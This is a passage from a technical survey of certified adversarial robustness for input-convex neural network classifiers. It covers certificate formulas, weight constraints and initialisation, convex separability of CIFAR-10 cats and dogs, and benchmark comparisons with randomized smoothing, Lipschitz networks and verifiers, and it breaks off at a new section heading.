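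The certificate is still valid. At x = μ, g has value 0.1 and slope −1 in v, so the theorem gives radii of 0.05 in l1, 0.07 in l2 and 0.1 in l-infinity. With a single pixel, the three norms are equal and the true distance is 0.1, so the l1 and l2 radii are too small only because of the Lipschitz constants.

A small change to the formula avoids that loss for this feature map. Let p_i and q_i be the slopes of g with respect to the two features of pixel i. Changing that pixel by δ_i lowers the tangent plane by at most (|p_i| + |q_i|)·|δ_i|. Dividing g by the dual norm of the vector with entries |p_i| + |q_i| therefore gives a valid radius without the Lipschitz constant. This radius is never smaller than the theorem's, and in the example it is 0.1 in every norm.

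### Keeping the weights nonnegative

Amos and colleagues train with ordinary gradient methods and set any negative constrained weight to zero after each update, a step called projection. *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) does the same with a minimum of 10⁻⁸ instead of zero. Another approach is to write each constrained weight as a non-negative function of a freely trained number, such as its square or exponential. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use a transformation of this kind for both the weights and the batch-normalisation parameters.

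Some researchers only add a penalty for negative weights to the training loss. This can leave some constrained weights slightly below zero, which may be acceptable in other applications, but a certificate requires all of them to be nonnegative. Negative values during training don't matter, because the certificate depends only on the final weights.

### Starting values

Standard initialisation draws random weights with mean zero, so positive and negative contributions to each sum largely cancel, but this cannot happen with nonnegative weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, a common rule for ReLU networks draws weights with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Making them all positive gives them an average of 0.036, so the weights entering each unit add up to about 36. Five such layers would multiply the average signal by tens of millions. The units in a layer also become too similar, since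 they all add up the same inputs with positive weights.

Pfrommer and colleagues instead start with small positive weights, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.005 for the constrained convolutions and between 0 and 0.003 for linear layers. A 3-by-3 kernel that reads 16 channels has 144 weights, which add up to about 0.36 on average. Each later convolution therefore initially adds a modest amount to what the residual connection carries. They chose these ranges by trial and suggested a more principled method as future work.

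In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) derive such a method for fully connected networks. They calculate how the mean and variance of the weighted sums, and the correlation between units, change from one layer to the next, and choose starting values that keep all three stable. The correlation can be zero only if the average weight is zero, so they fix it at one half as a compromise. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, their formulas give weights with a mean of 0.0019 and a standard deviation of 0.032. They draw these weights from a log-normal distribution, which produces many tiny weights and a few large ones. Each unit's constant starts at about −0.74 to bring the average weighted sum back to zero.

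With these starting values and no direct connections, their networks learned CIFAR-10 about as well as an unconstrained fully connected network. That is weak evidence about certifiable classifiers, because the decision functions of a ten-class network are differences of convex logits. A more relevant experiment used twelve yes-or-no toxicity tests on small molecules, with one convex output per test. Hoedt and Klambauer measured the chance that a network ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one. The average over the tests was 80.6% with their method and 78.3% with standard initialisation, whether or not the network had direct connections. The results were close to those of an unconstrained network. Hoedt and Klambauer had not yet obtained good results with convolutional networks, and suspected that the more complicated correlations in convolutional layers were the cause.

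### Training for larger radii

Pfrommer and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the network's gradient with respect to its input, a technique called Jacobian regularisation. The certified radius is the output divided by the dual norm of this gradient, so a smaller gradient means a larger radius if the output stays the same. Scaling down the whole function would also reduce the penalty, but it would leave every radius unchanged. The ordinary classification loss counteracts this because it is lower for confident correct answers.

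The penalty uses the l2 length of the gradient, but it also helps in the l1 and l-infinity norms. The l1 radius depends on the gradient's largest absolute entry, which is never greater than its l2 length. The l-infinity radius depends on the sum of the absolute entries, which is at most √d times the l2 length for an input with d numbers. The network loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs because of the penalty.

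### What the networks can express

An input-convex ReLU network computes the maximum of finitely many planes. Conversely, a large enough network can compute any such maximum, one plane at a time. For three planes p1, p2 and p3,

max(p1, p2, p3) = p3 + max(0, max(0, p1 − p2) + p2 − p3).

The inner ReLU enters the outer one with weight +1, and everything else comes directly from the input. Each additional plane requires one more layer, so m planes require m − 1 hidden layers. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) proves an exact result of this type and uses it to extend to networks the known rates at which maxima of planes approximate convex functions. On a bounded region, the maximum of enough tangent planes approximates any convex function as closely as desired, so networks that satisfy the sign constraints can do the same.

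The number of layers needed depends on the function. The function |x1| + … + |xd| is the maximum of 2^d planes, but one hidden layer of d units can compute it because |x| = 2·max(0, x) − x. One hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x1, x2). Each hidden unit creates a crease along an entire straight line, and with nonnegative output weights the creases cannot cancel. The creases of max(0, x1, x2) are three rays that meet at the origin, and none of them continues past the origin.

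Some of this need for depth comes from the choice of ReLU. A maxout unit outputs the larger of two weighted sums, and is also convex and nondecreasing. Two layers of maxout units can compute max(0, x1, x2, x3) by taking the larger number in each of two pairs and then the larger of the two results. A ReLU unit can be used to compute the larger of A and B as B + max(0, A − B), but if B comes from a hidden unit, this formula requires a negative weight that the sign constraints forbid. A longer version of the crease argument shows that two hidden ReLU layers cannot compute max(0, x1, x2, x3) under these constraints. For eight planes, the pairwise method takes three maxout layers, while the ReLU construction above takes seven.

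Without sign constraints on the weights, the choice between ReLU and maxout hardly matters. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that a ReLU network can reproduce any such maxout network with the same number of layers and at most three times the width. They credit Bakaev and colleagues with showing in 2025 that among input-convex networks, maxout is strictly more expressive. Maxout's advantage must be that it needs fewer layers for some functions, because an input-convex maxout network computes a maximum of finitely many planes, and a deep enough input-convex ReLU network can compute the same maximum.

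Neither type can represent a curved function exactly. For example, the graph of the l2 distance from a point in the plane is a round cone, and an approximation built from 16 tangent planes comes within about 2% of it but has flat sides. Liu and colleagues use second-order-cone input-convex networks, which add two kinds of term to the output of a ReLU network: squared lengths ‖B·x + e‖² with positive weights, and plain lengths ‖A·x + d‖ with nonnegative weights. Both are convex, and a single length term represents the cone exactly. The tangent-plane certificate applies unchanged. Exact minimisation is harder because the linear program becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem that also allows constraints on l2 lengths.

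## Which classes a convex decision function can separate

A large enough input-convex network can approximate any convex function, so what it can classify depends mainly on what convexity allows. A convex decision function g assigns an input to the non-sensitive class when g(x) ≤ 0. These inputs always form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The proof takes one use of the chord inequality. If g(x) ≤ 0 and g(z) ≤ 0, then for every t between 0 and 1

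g(t·x + (1 − t)·z) ≤ t·g(x) + (1 − t)·g(z) ≤ 0.

The set is also closed (it includes its own boundary), because a finite convex function is continuous. All other inputs belong to the sensitive class, which can surround the set but cannot form a hole in it. For example, if dogs are the non-sensitive class and the classifier labels two photographs "dog", it must give the same label to every blend of the two. A feature map can loosen this restriction, because the set then only has to be convex in the features.

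### Every closed convex region is possible

Pfrommer and colleagues also prove the converse. For every nonempty closed convex set X, there is a convex function that is positive outside X and at most zero on it. They use the distance d_X(x) from x to the nearest point of X. To see that this function is convex, take two inputs x and z whose nearest points in X are p and q. The blend t·p + (1 − t)·q also lies in X, so

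d_X(t·x + (1 − t)·z) ≤ ‖t·(x − p) + (1 − t)·(z − q)‖ ≤ t·d_X(x) + (1 − t)·d_X(z).

With l2 distance, this function also has the best possible l2 certificates. Its gradient outside X has length 1, so the tangent-plane radius at x is d_X(x), the true distance to the boundary. Squaring the function doesn't change any predictions, but it makes the gradient length 2·d_X(x), which halves the certified radius. Two classifiers with the same decision region can therefore have different certificates.

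In some applications, the correct region is convex. For example, Christianson and colleagues approximate the set of safe power-flow plans, which is a polyhedron. There is no similar reason to expect the set of dog photographs or the set of clean program files to be convex.

### Convex separability

An ordered pair of sets is convexly separable if some closed convex set contains the second and excludes the first. The sensitive class comes first because it has to lie outside the convex region. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Any convex set that contains the points also contains their hull, so a pair of finite datasets is convexly separable exactly when no sensitive point lies in the hull of the non-sensitive ones.

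Whether a convex function can separate two classes may depend on which one is sensitive, as Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate with a cluster of points inside a ring. Suppose the cluster fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the ring is a circle of radius 2 with the same center. If the ring is the sensitive class, a disc of radius 1.5 separates the two. If the cluster is the sensitive class, no convex function can separate them, because any convex set that contains the ring also contains everything inside it. A designer cannot choose the easier direction, since the attacker's motive determines which class needs protection.

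Adding |x| as a feature makes the reverse direction possible. With φ(x) = (x, |x|), the function

g = 1.7 − |x1| − |x2|

is linear in the features and therefore convex in them. It is positive on the whole cluster, where |x1| + |x2| is at most 1.41, and negative on the ring, where the sum is at least 2.

The method fails if the ring is too close to the cluster. Suppose the ring has radius 1.3. The cluster point (0.65, 0.65) lies halfway between the ring points (1.3, 0) and (0, 1.3), and its features, (0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65), are also halfway between theirs. A convex function of the features that is at most zero at both ring points must therefore be at most zero at the cluster point too.

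The squared length ‖x‖² is a more powerful feature. Adding it to the input lifts the data onto a bowl-shaped surface where no point is a weighted average of others, so any two finite datasets without a common point become convexly separable in both directions. However, the certified radii become much smaller, because the map (x, ‖x‖²) has an l2 Lipschitz constant of about 111 for CIFAR-10 images with colour values between 0 and 1.

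The asymmetry also appears with photographs. When Pfrommer and colleagues trained cats-and-dogs classifiers without a feature map, accuracy on unaltered images was about 7 percentage points higher with dogs as the sensitive class than with cats. With their absolute-value features, the two choices of sensitive class performed about equally well.

### What ReLU networks can fit

Pfrommer and colleagues prove two theorems about input-convex ReLU networks without a feature map. On any bounded convex set of inputs, such a network can reproduce the predictions of any convex decision function, except on a subset of arbitrarily small volume. If two finite datasets are convexly separable, some such network classifies every point in them correctly.

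Both proofs approximate the decision function g from below, because the distance function is exactly zero throughout X and an approximation that was slightly too high would put the whole region in the wrong class. Pfrommer and colleagues subtract a small constant from g before approximating it, and make the constant smaller at each step. The outputs of the resulting networks rise towards g but stay below it. All of the networks classify the non-sensitive inputs correctly, since g ≤ 0 there. The only errors are at inputs where g is positive but the network's output is not. Each of these inputs is classified correctly from some step on, so the volume of the errors shrinks to zero. In a finite dataset, all points are classified correctly from some step on.

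The guarantee about volume is weak for photographs, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and could all lie in the small subset where the network is wrong. The theorem about finite datasets avoids this problem, but neither theorem limits how large the network may need to be. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of a convex function that an unconstrained network with two hidden layers can compute but an input-convex network with the same architecture cannot.

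### Cats and dogs

Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether real images are convexly separable, using the 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images in the CIFAR-10 training set. For each cat image, they computed the blend of all the dog images that came closest to it in the l2 norm, and they did the same for each dog image with the cat images. An exact match would have placed the image in the other class's convex hull, but every blend had an l1 error of at least 52, with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one typical cat, the errors were 295 in l1, 6.65 in l2 and 0.38 in l-infinity, so the blend's colour values were off by an average of about 24 on a scale of 0 to 255.

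The training set is therefore convexly separable in both directions, so some input-convex network must fit it perfectly. This result covers only the original images. Adding cropped and mirrored copies, as researchers often do in training, would enlarge both hulls.

Because the l1 norm in 3,072 dimensions is at most 55.4 times the l2 norm, the errors also imply that every image is at an l2 distance of at least 0.93 from the other class's hull. The distance function to the dogs' hull would therefore classify every training image correctly and certify every training cat at an l2 radius of at least 0.93.

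The same computation supplies the weights of a perfect ReLU network. Let p_i be the blend of dogs closest to cat x_i, and let a_i = x_i − p_i. Then a_i·(y − p_i) ≤ 0 for every dog y, since otherwise moving p_i slightly towards y would bring it closer to the cat. Now define

f(x) = max(0, a_1·(x − p_1)) + … + max(0, a_5000·(x − p_5000)).

This is an input-convex network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units. Its output is zero at every dog. At cat x_i, the output is at least a_i·a_i, the squared distance from the hull, which is more than 0.86. Subtracting 0.4 from the output leaves room for rounding errors in both classes.

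A perfect fit to the training data may be useless on new images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how many CIFAR test images lie in the convex hull of the training images, testing small patches and shrunken versions of the images. The share fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and was negligible long before full image size. A classifier whose non-sensitive region was exactly the hull of the training dogs would therefore label almost every new dog a cat. A useful region must extend well beyond the hull while excluding cats, and many such regions fit the training data equally well.

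### The gap between possible and achieved accuracy

The networks that Pfrommer and colleagues actually trained were far from a perfect fit. The table gives their results without a feature map or altered copies of the images. Always guessing the same class would give 50% accuracy.

| Sensitive class | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Dogs | 77.2% | 63.9% |

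They posed the gap as an open problem: learn an input-convex ReLU network with 100% training accuracy on these images. The construction above solves the problem as stated, though it requires solving 5,000 optimisation problems. But they present the problem as a challenge to make input-convex networks overfit as ordinary networks do, which suggests that they want a training method that reaches 100%. No later work appears to have reported one. Solving the problem might not produce a better classifier, since training accuracy already exceeds test accuracy by 16 points for cats and 13 for dogs.

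Part of the gap may come from the architecture. A convolutional network with 16 channels applies the same few weights across the whole image, so it is not guaranteed to be able to represent a perfect fit. But evidence also suggests that constrained networks are hard to train. In *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020) trained networks with one convex logit for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Comparing several convex logits can produce non-convex regions, so these networks had more freedom than a single convex output allows. But a fully connected version reached only 73.27% training accuracy, compared with 98 to 99% for an unconstrained network. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the unconstrained network memorised them all, while the convex one stayed at 10%, which is chance level. Large enough networks with ten convex logits can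 represent any labelling of distinct images, so convexity alone does not explain this failure.

Sivaprasad and colleagues regard the resistance to memorisation as an advantage. Their fully connected convex network reached 69.89% test accuracy, against 63.83% for the unconstrained one. A convolutional version reached 93.2% in training and 90.6% in testing, so the sign constraints do not always prevent a good fit. Hoedt and Klambauer did not observe the same benefit on new data. They successfully trained ten-class convex networks by using better starting values, which suggests that poor initialisation explains some of the earlier difficulty, but this does not resolve the problem with a single convex output.

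*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves learning guarantees for input-convex polynomial networks when the learner can choose which inputs to query. The cats-and-dogs problem instead involves ReLU networks and a fixed set of photographs.

Combining several convex regions also gets around the restriction. Sivaprasad and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into animals and other objects, and trained several networks with one convex output each, plus an ordinary network that set each one's weight for a given image. Test accuracy rose with every network they added and approached the 89.63% of an unconstrained network. The tangent-plane certificate does not cover such a combination, because a change to the image can also change the weights.

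### Random data in high dimensions

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that high dimension makes convex separability common, and prove a theorem about random data to support this. Draw M sensitive and N non-sensitive points in d dimensions, with every coordinate independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The probability that they are convexly separable is at least

1 − (1 − M!·N!/(M + N)!)^d,

and it is 1 if d is at least M + N. The formula is the probability that in at least one coordinate, every sensitive point has a lower value than every non-sensitive point. If there is such a coordinate, a slab that contains the non-sensitive points and excludes the others separates the two sets. All (M + N)! orderings of the points along a coordinate are equally likely, and M!·N! of them put the sensitive points first.

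With three points per class, each coordinate works with probability 1/20. The bound is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 in five dimensions. It jumps to 1 in six, because once there are at least as many dimensions as points, a hyperplane can separate the classes however the points are labelled. A linear classifier would then fit just as well.

The formula greatly understates the probability that the two sets are convexly separable. In three or more dimensions, this probability is 1, because three points form a triangle, which has no volume, so a random point has zero chance of lying in it. In two dimensions, the formula gives 0.10, but the true probability is at least 0.77. A random triangle in a square covers 11/144 of it on average, so the chance that it contains any of the three sensitive points is at most 0.23.

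For 5,000 points per class in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰⁵, and the guarantee of probability 1 would require 10,000 dimensions, so the theorem does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. Older results on random convex hulls come much closer to explaining it. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates Wendel's formula for points drawn symmetrically around a given point. In d dimensions, the probability that the hull of N such points misses the given point equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so the hull needs about 2d points for an even chance of containing it. Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001 that no distribution with a probability density gives the hull a higher chance of containing the point, as *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) recounts.

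The dogs' hull is formed from 5,000 points, fewer than twice the input dimension (2 × 3,072 = 6,144). If dog photographs behave like independent draws from a distribution with a density, the chance that their hull contains a given independently chosen cat is at most the probability of more than 3,071 heads in 4,999 fair coin tosses, which is below 10⁻⁵⁶. The chance that it contains any of 5,000 such cats is therefore below 10⁻⁵². The argument does not depend on what the pictures show, so a random division of the same photographs into two equal groups would almost certainly be convexly separable too.

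Real photographs might not fill all 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues show that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, and if that were below about 2,500, the coin-tossing bound would be useless. But the bound allows for the worst case, a point near the middle of the data, and most random points in high dimensions lie far from the middle. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) proves that if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a ball in only 100 dimensions, the probability that none of them lies in the convex hull of the others is above 99%. Any division of those points into two classes would then be convexly separable in both directions.

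The distances to the hull depend more on the content of the images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images still fall outside the training hull after the pixel values in every image are randomly shuffled, but that real test images lie much closer to the hull than random data do. A convex classifier could exploit this if new dog images were closer to the hull of the training dog images than cat images are. Pfrommer and colleagues did not make that comparison, since they measured only the distances between the two classes in the training set.

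## What the certificates achieved in tests

In 2023, Pfrommer and colleagues compared their convex classifiers with seven other certification methods on four two-class tasks. In the l1 norm, their certified radii matched or exceeded those of every other method. In the l2 and l-infinity norms, their radii were competitive but not the largest. Computing a radius took two or three milliseconds, while randomized smoothing took between two seconds and two minutes.

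### Four tasks and seven rivals

Two of the tasks are easy. One is to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The other uses Malimg, a collection of malware files stored as 512-by-512 images. The harder tasks are to tell shirts from T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Pfrommer and colleagues picked pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, unlike ships, which are easy to recognise from the blue water around them.

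The malware task uses a single malware family, Allaple.A (2,949 files), in place of clean software, because licences generally prevent researchers from distributing ordinary programs. The sensitive class is an equal number of files chosen at random from 24 other families.

Four of the competing methods add noise to the input. Three use randomized smoothing, with Gaussian, Laplacian and uniform noise respectively, and the fourth, splitting, is a related deterministic method designed for the l1 norm. Two more methods use Lipschitz networks. The layers of the Cayley network preserve l2 length, and the units of the l-infinity-distance network compute l-infinity distances. The last method is the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, applied to a small ReLU network.

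### The threshold and the accuracy surface

The threshold τ trades accuracy on the non-sensitive class for certificates on the sensitive one, so a single number cannot describe a classifier's performance. Pfrommer and colleagues define Γ(r, τ) as the share of sensitive test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at radius r when the threshold is τ. At r = 0, this is the ordinary accuracy on the sensitive class. They plot Γ as a surface over the radius and the difference between the two classes' accuracies, which they use in place of τ because τ's units mean nothing by themselves. The surface adds the radius as another dimension to the ROC curve, which plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.

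For a convex classifier, computing the whole surface takes little more computation than computing one point on it, because changing τ shifts the output but does not change the gradient. Suppose there is no feature map, g is 2 and the dual norm of the gradient is 0.5. The same two passes through the network then give a certified radius of 4 at τ = 0, 6 at τ = 1 and 2 at τ = −1.

Pfrommer and colleagues thought the full surface required too much computation for conventional methods, so they compared all methods at the threshold where accuracy is the same for both classes. For a network with ordinary outputs, they found this threshold from the ROC curve. With smoothing, the underlying network's threshold affects the majority vote only indirectly, so they used a binary search until the two accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. They balanced the accuracies on the test set, which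 treats the methods alike, but an operator would have to choose the threshold without the test labels.

The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test inputs after balancing, in per cent.

| Method | 3s and 8s | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex classifier | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 99.8 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Laplacian smoothing | 99.8 | 98.0 | 82.1 | 66.6 |
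| Uniform smoothing | 99.6 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 67.2 |
| Splitting | 98.4 | 98.6 | 85.8 | 73.0 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 99.2 | 97.7 | 83.9 | 61.6 |
| Cayley network | 100 | – | 87.5 | 76.1 |
| L-infinity-distance network | 100 | – | 79.4 | – |

Each figure comes from the first 1,000 test inputs. At an accuracy of 68%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the convex classifier's small lead over smoothing on cats and dogs means little. Its 8-point deficit against the Cayley network is more substantial.

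### Results in each norm

The convex classifiers did best in the l1 norm, where only alpha-beta-CROWN came close. On malware, their radii were two orders of magnitude larger than those from smoothing.

The noise level and the number of noisy copies limit the radius that smoothing can certify. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Pfrommer and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.1% for their smoothing radii. Even a unanimous vote then gives p = 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. With their malware setting of σ = 14, the maximum is about 53. A hundredfold improvement suggests that the convex radii run into the thousands, for files of 262,144 bytes.

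In the l2 norm, the radii certified by the convex networks were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In the l-infinity norm, the distance networks did much better than the other methods on digits and shirts. They did no better than chance at telling cats from dogs, although they learned to tell planes from cars. The convex networks' radii were comparable to those from smoothing and alpha-beta-CROWN on all four tasks.

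Much of this pattern follows from the dual norm. Without a feature map, a convex classifier's l1 radius is larger than its l2 radius by the factor ‖v‖₂/‖v‖∞, where v is the gradient. For an input of d numbers, this factor is at most √d, which is 28 for the digits, 55 for the colour photographs and 512 for the malware files. Gaussian smoothing certifies the same radius in both norms, because it certifies an l2 ball and the largest l1 ball that fits inside has the same radius. A convex classifier with a slightly smaller l2 radius than smoothing can therefore have an l1 radius hundreds of times larger, but only on large inputs.

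Converting a Gaussian certificate from l2 to l-infinity divides its radius by √d. The convex classifier's radius shrinks by a factor of ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂, which is at most √d, so the classifier compares with Gaussian smoothing at least as well in l-infinity as in l2. The distance networks need no conversion because their certificates are already for l-infinity balls.

### Time per certificate

The table gives the average time per input in seconds. The other two kinds of smoothing took almost exactly as long as the Gaussian kind.

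| Method | 3s and 8s | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex classifier | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley network | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| L-infinity-distance network | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | – |

The alpha-beta-CROWN figures are for a yes-or-no answer at one radius, with a limit of 30 seconds, so finding the largest certifiable radius would take several times longer. The smoothing figures are also probably too favourable. To save time, Pfrommer and colleagues evaluated 10,000 noisy copies and scaled the votes up as if there had been 100,000. The reported smoothing radii are therefore projections, and real certificates with 100,000 copies would take roughly ten times as long.

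The Cayley network was faster than the convex classifier on digits. A Lipschitz certificate needs only the forward pass, while the convex one also needs a gradient. On cats and dogs, the Cayley network took about 25 times as long as the convex classifier, but it was a larger network of a different kind from the one used on digits. Brau and colleagues point out that the constrained weights can be computed once and stored, so the extra work is a Fourier transform and its inverse in each convolutional layer. The convex classifier has a large speed advantage over smoothing and branch and bound, but a much smaller one over Lipschitz networks.

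Besides being slow, smoothing gives random predictions as well as random certificates, because each prediction is a vote over a fresh sample of noise. Pfrommer and colleagues note that someone who keeps resubmitting an altered input, even one within the certified radius, will eventually get a wrong answer.

### What the penalty and the feature map contribute

Pfrommer and colleagues varied the strength λ of the gradient penalty on the cats and dogs classification task. Without the penalty, accuracy was 72.6%. It fell to 70.6% at λ = 0.0025, 68.2% at 0.005, 68.0% at 0.0075 and 65.8% at 0.01, while the certified radii grew. They used 0.0075 in the main comparison, so the larger radii there came with a 4.6-point drop in accuracy. Raising λ further brought little additional benefit.

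The feature map (x − μ, |x − μ|) raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.6% with cats as the sensitive class, and from 66.4% to 72.4% with dogs. It generally made the certified radii smaller because of its Lipschitz constant. A tighter formula avoids this constant, but the reported results do not use it, so the same trained networks can certify larger radii than those reported.

Another experiment covered all 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits, with 10 passes through the training data instead of 60. Median certified radii varied at least from 10 to 20 in l1, from 1 to 3 in l2 and from 0.05 to 0.15 in l-infinity. Pairs that included a 0 or a 1 were typically easy. The hardest pairs included 3 and 8, 2 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. Swapping the sensitive class usually made little difference, which is surprising because the architecture treats the two classes so differently. The clearest exceptions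 were 1 against 9 and 4 against 8, and nobody seems to have explained why.

### How fair the comparison was

The charts count only certificates for the sensitive class. That is the right measure for a spam filter, but it leaves out the certificates that most of the competing methods also provide for the other class.

The methods also used very different networks. Smoothing used standard image networks of up to 40 layers. On cats and dogs, these trained for 1,200 passes through the data, compared with 150 for the convex classifier. Alpha-beta-CROWN used a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, because its running time can grow exponentially with network size. The 61.6% accuracy on cats and dogs is due more to this small network than to the verifier. Pfrommer and colleagues trained the network to resist l-infinity attacks, even though the main comparison was in l1. Alpha-beta-CROWN was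 still the closest rival in l1, so a better-matched network might well have changed the ranking.

The l1 charts put competing methods with l-infinity certificates at a large disadvantage. An l-infinity certificate of radius R converts to an l1 certificate of the same radius. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that radius cannot exceed 1 unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label, while the charts for digits, shirts and photographs extend to l1 radii of 15 or more. Splitting was designed for l1, but it covers only changes in fixed steps.

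The malware result is the most impressive, but it is the weakest evidence of robustness in practice. A single malware family is probably much more uniform than legitimate software, so it should be easier to enclose in a convex region. The l1 norm is also a poor measure of the changes malware writers make. They can reorder instructions, or insert a byte near the start of a file, which shifts everything after it by one position. In a file of random bytes, the insertion changes the input by about 87,000 in the l1 norm, far more than any of the certificates covers.

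On the same four tasks, one simple architecture gave deterministic certificates in all three norms without being retrained for each. The evidence that it leads in l1 is good for small images and suggestive for large files. The tests do not show that convex classifiers are accurate enough for difficult images.

### Rival methods since 2023

Rival methods have improved a great deal, especially in the l2 norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders there. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much Lipschitz networks have improved. All the figures are for ten classes, and the certificates protect every class.

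| Network | Accuracy | Certified at l2 radius 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Cayley network | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Larger LipNeXt, trained with extra synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The convex classifier's 68.0% on cats and dogs is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's 92.7% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, because cats and dogs are two of the hardest classes to tell apart. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so LipNeXt made 730 errors. Even if every error were on a cat or a dog, LipNeXt would still label 63.5% of the cats and dogs correctly, while choosing among ten classes instead of two. Its actual accuracy on them is almost certainly much higher.

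The radii differ too. The 2023 charts for cats and dogs go up to an l2 radius of 6, more than 40 times 36/255. A method that does better at small radii may not do better at large ones.

Lipschitz networks now also work on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Hu and colleagues report 57.0% accuracy there, with 41.2% certified at radius 36/255. A model trained for radius 1 reaches 41.0% accuracy, with 22.4% certified. Brau and colleagues know of no transformers (the architecture behind language models) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

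Smoothing now gives stronger certificates and takes less computation. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii from adding different amounts of noise to different pixels. "Asymmetric" refers here to the noise, not to protecting one class. The certified region extends further in some directions than in others, and the pixel with the least noise limits the size of the ordinary ball that the method can guarantee.

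*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results from a small Nvidia board for l1, the convex classifier's best norm. Certified accuracy falls from 83.8% at radius 0.5 to 75.7% at radius 3. Both figures are higher than the 2023 convex classifier's accuracy on unaltered images of cats and dogs. However, the older charts extend to l1 radii of 30, and the newer results don't show which method has higher certified accuracy at those larger radii.

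The 2023 experiments did not include the tests that have become standard in research on l-infinity certificates. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the usual set-up, a seven-layer convolutional network tested on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods have been the undisputed leaders at the larger radius.

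Verifiers are also no longer limited to networks with a single hidden layer, and modern ones can handle millions of parameters, according to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested five leading verifiers on problems with known answers and found numerical weaknesses and a programming error. One family of problems uses a concave decision function, a constant minus a convex ReLU network, on an l-infinity ball. Checking the corners of the ball proves the answer. The problems can still be hard for general verifiers, which approximate many of the ReLUs separately and do not exploit the concavity. Convex and concave networks therefore still benefit from verification methods that use their structure.

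Tight bounds still take a lot of computation for ordinary networks. In a comparison in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a fast relaxation certified 52.31% of inputs in 0.31 minutes per image, while a semidefinite relaxation, a tighter kind of convex approximation, certified 86.15% but took 329 minutes. Combining several methods cut the time to 45 minutes with no loss of certificates. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) explains that semidefinite relaxations become looser as networks get deeper, and that solving them for deep networks is often impractical. The convex classifier, by comparison, produces certificates in milliseconds.

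No one appears to have retested convex classifiers against the newer methods. Hu and colleagues' comparisons and Brau and colleagues' overview of certified defences both leave out convex classifiers. Anderson and colleagues studied the one-sided setting later in 2023, but with a different kind of network.

Training methods for input-convex networks have since improved, first with Hoedt and Klambauer's starting values and then with the method in *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (2026), which had the highest median test accuracy of the four compared on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results for both methods measure accuracy on unaltered images in ten-class tests. It is not known whether better training would also enlarge the certified radii of a two-class convex classifier, but the 2023 networks are small enough that finding out should take little computation.

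## Why comparing several convex logits makes verification intractable

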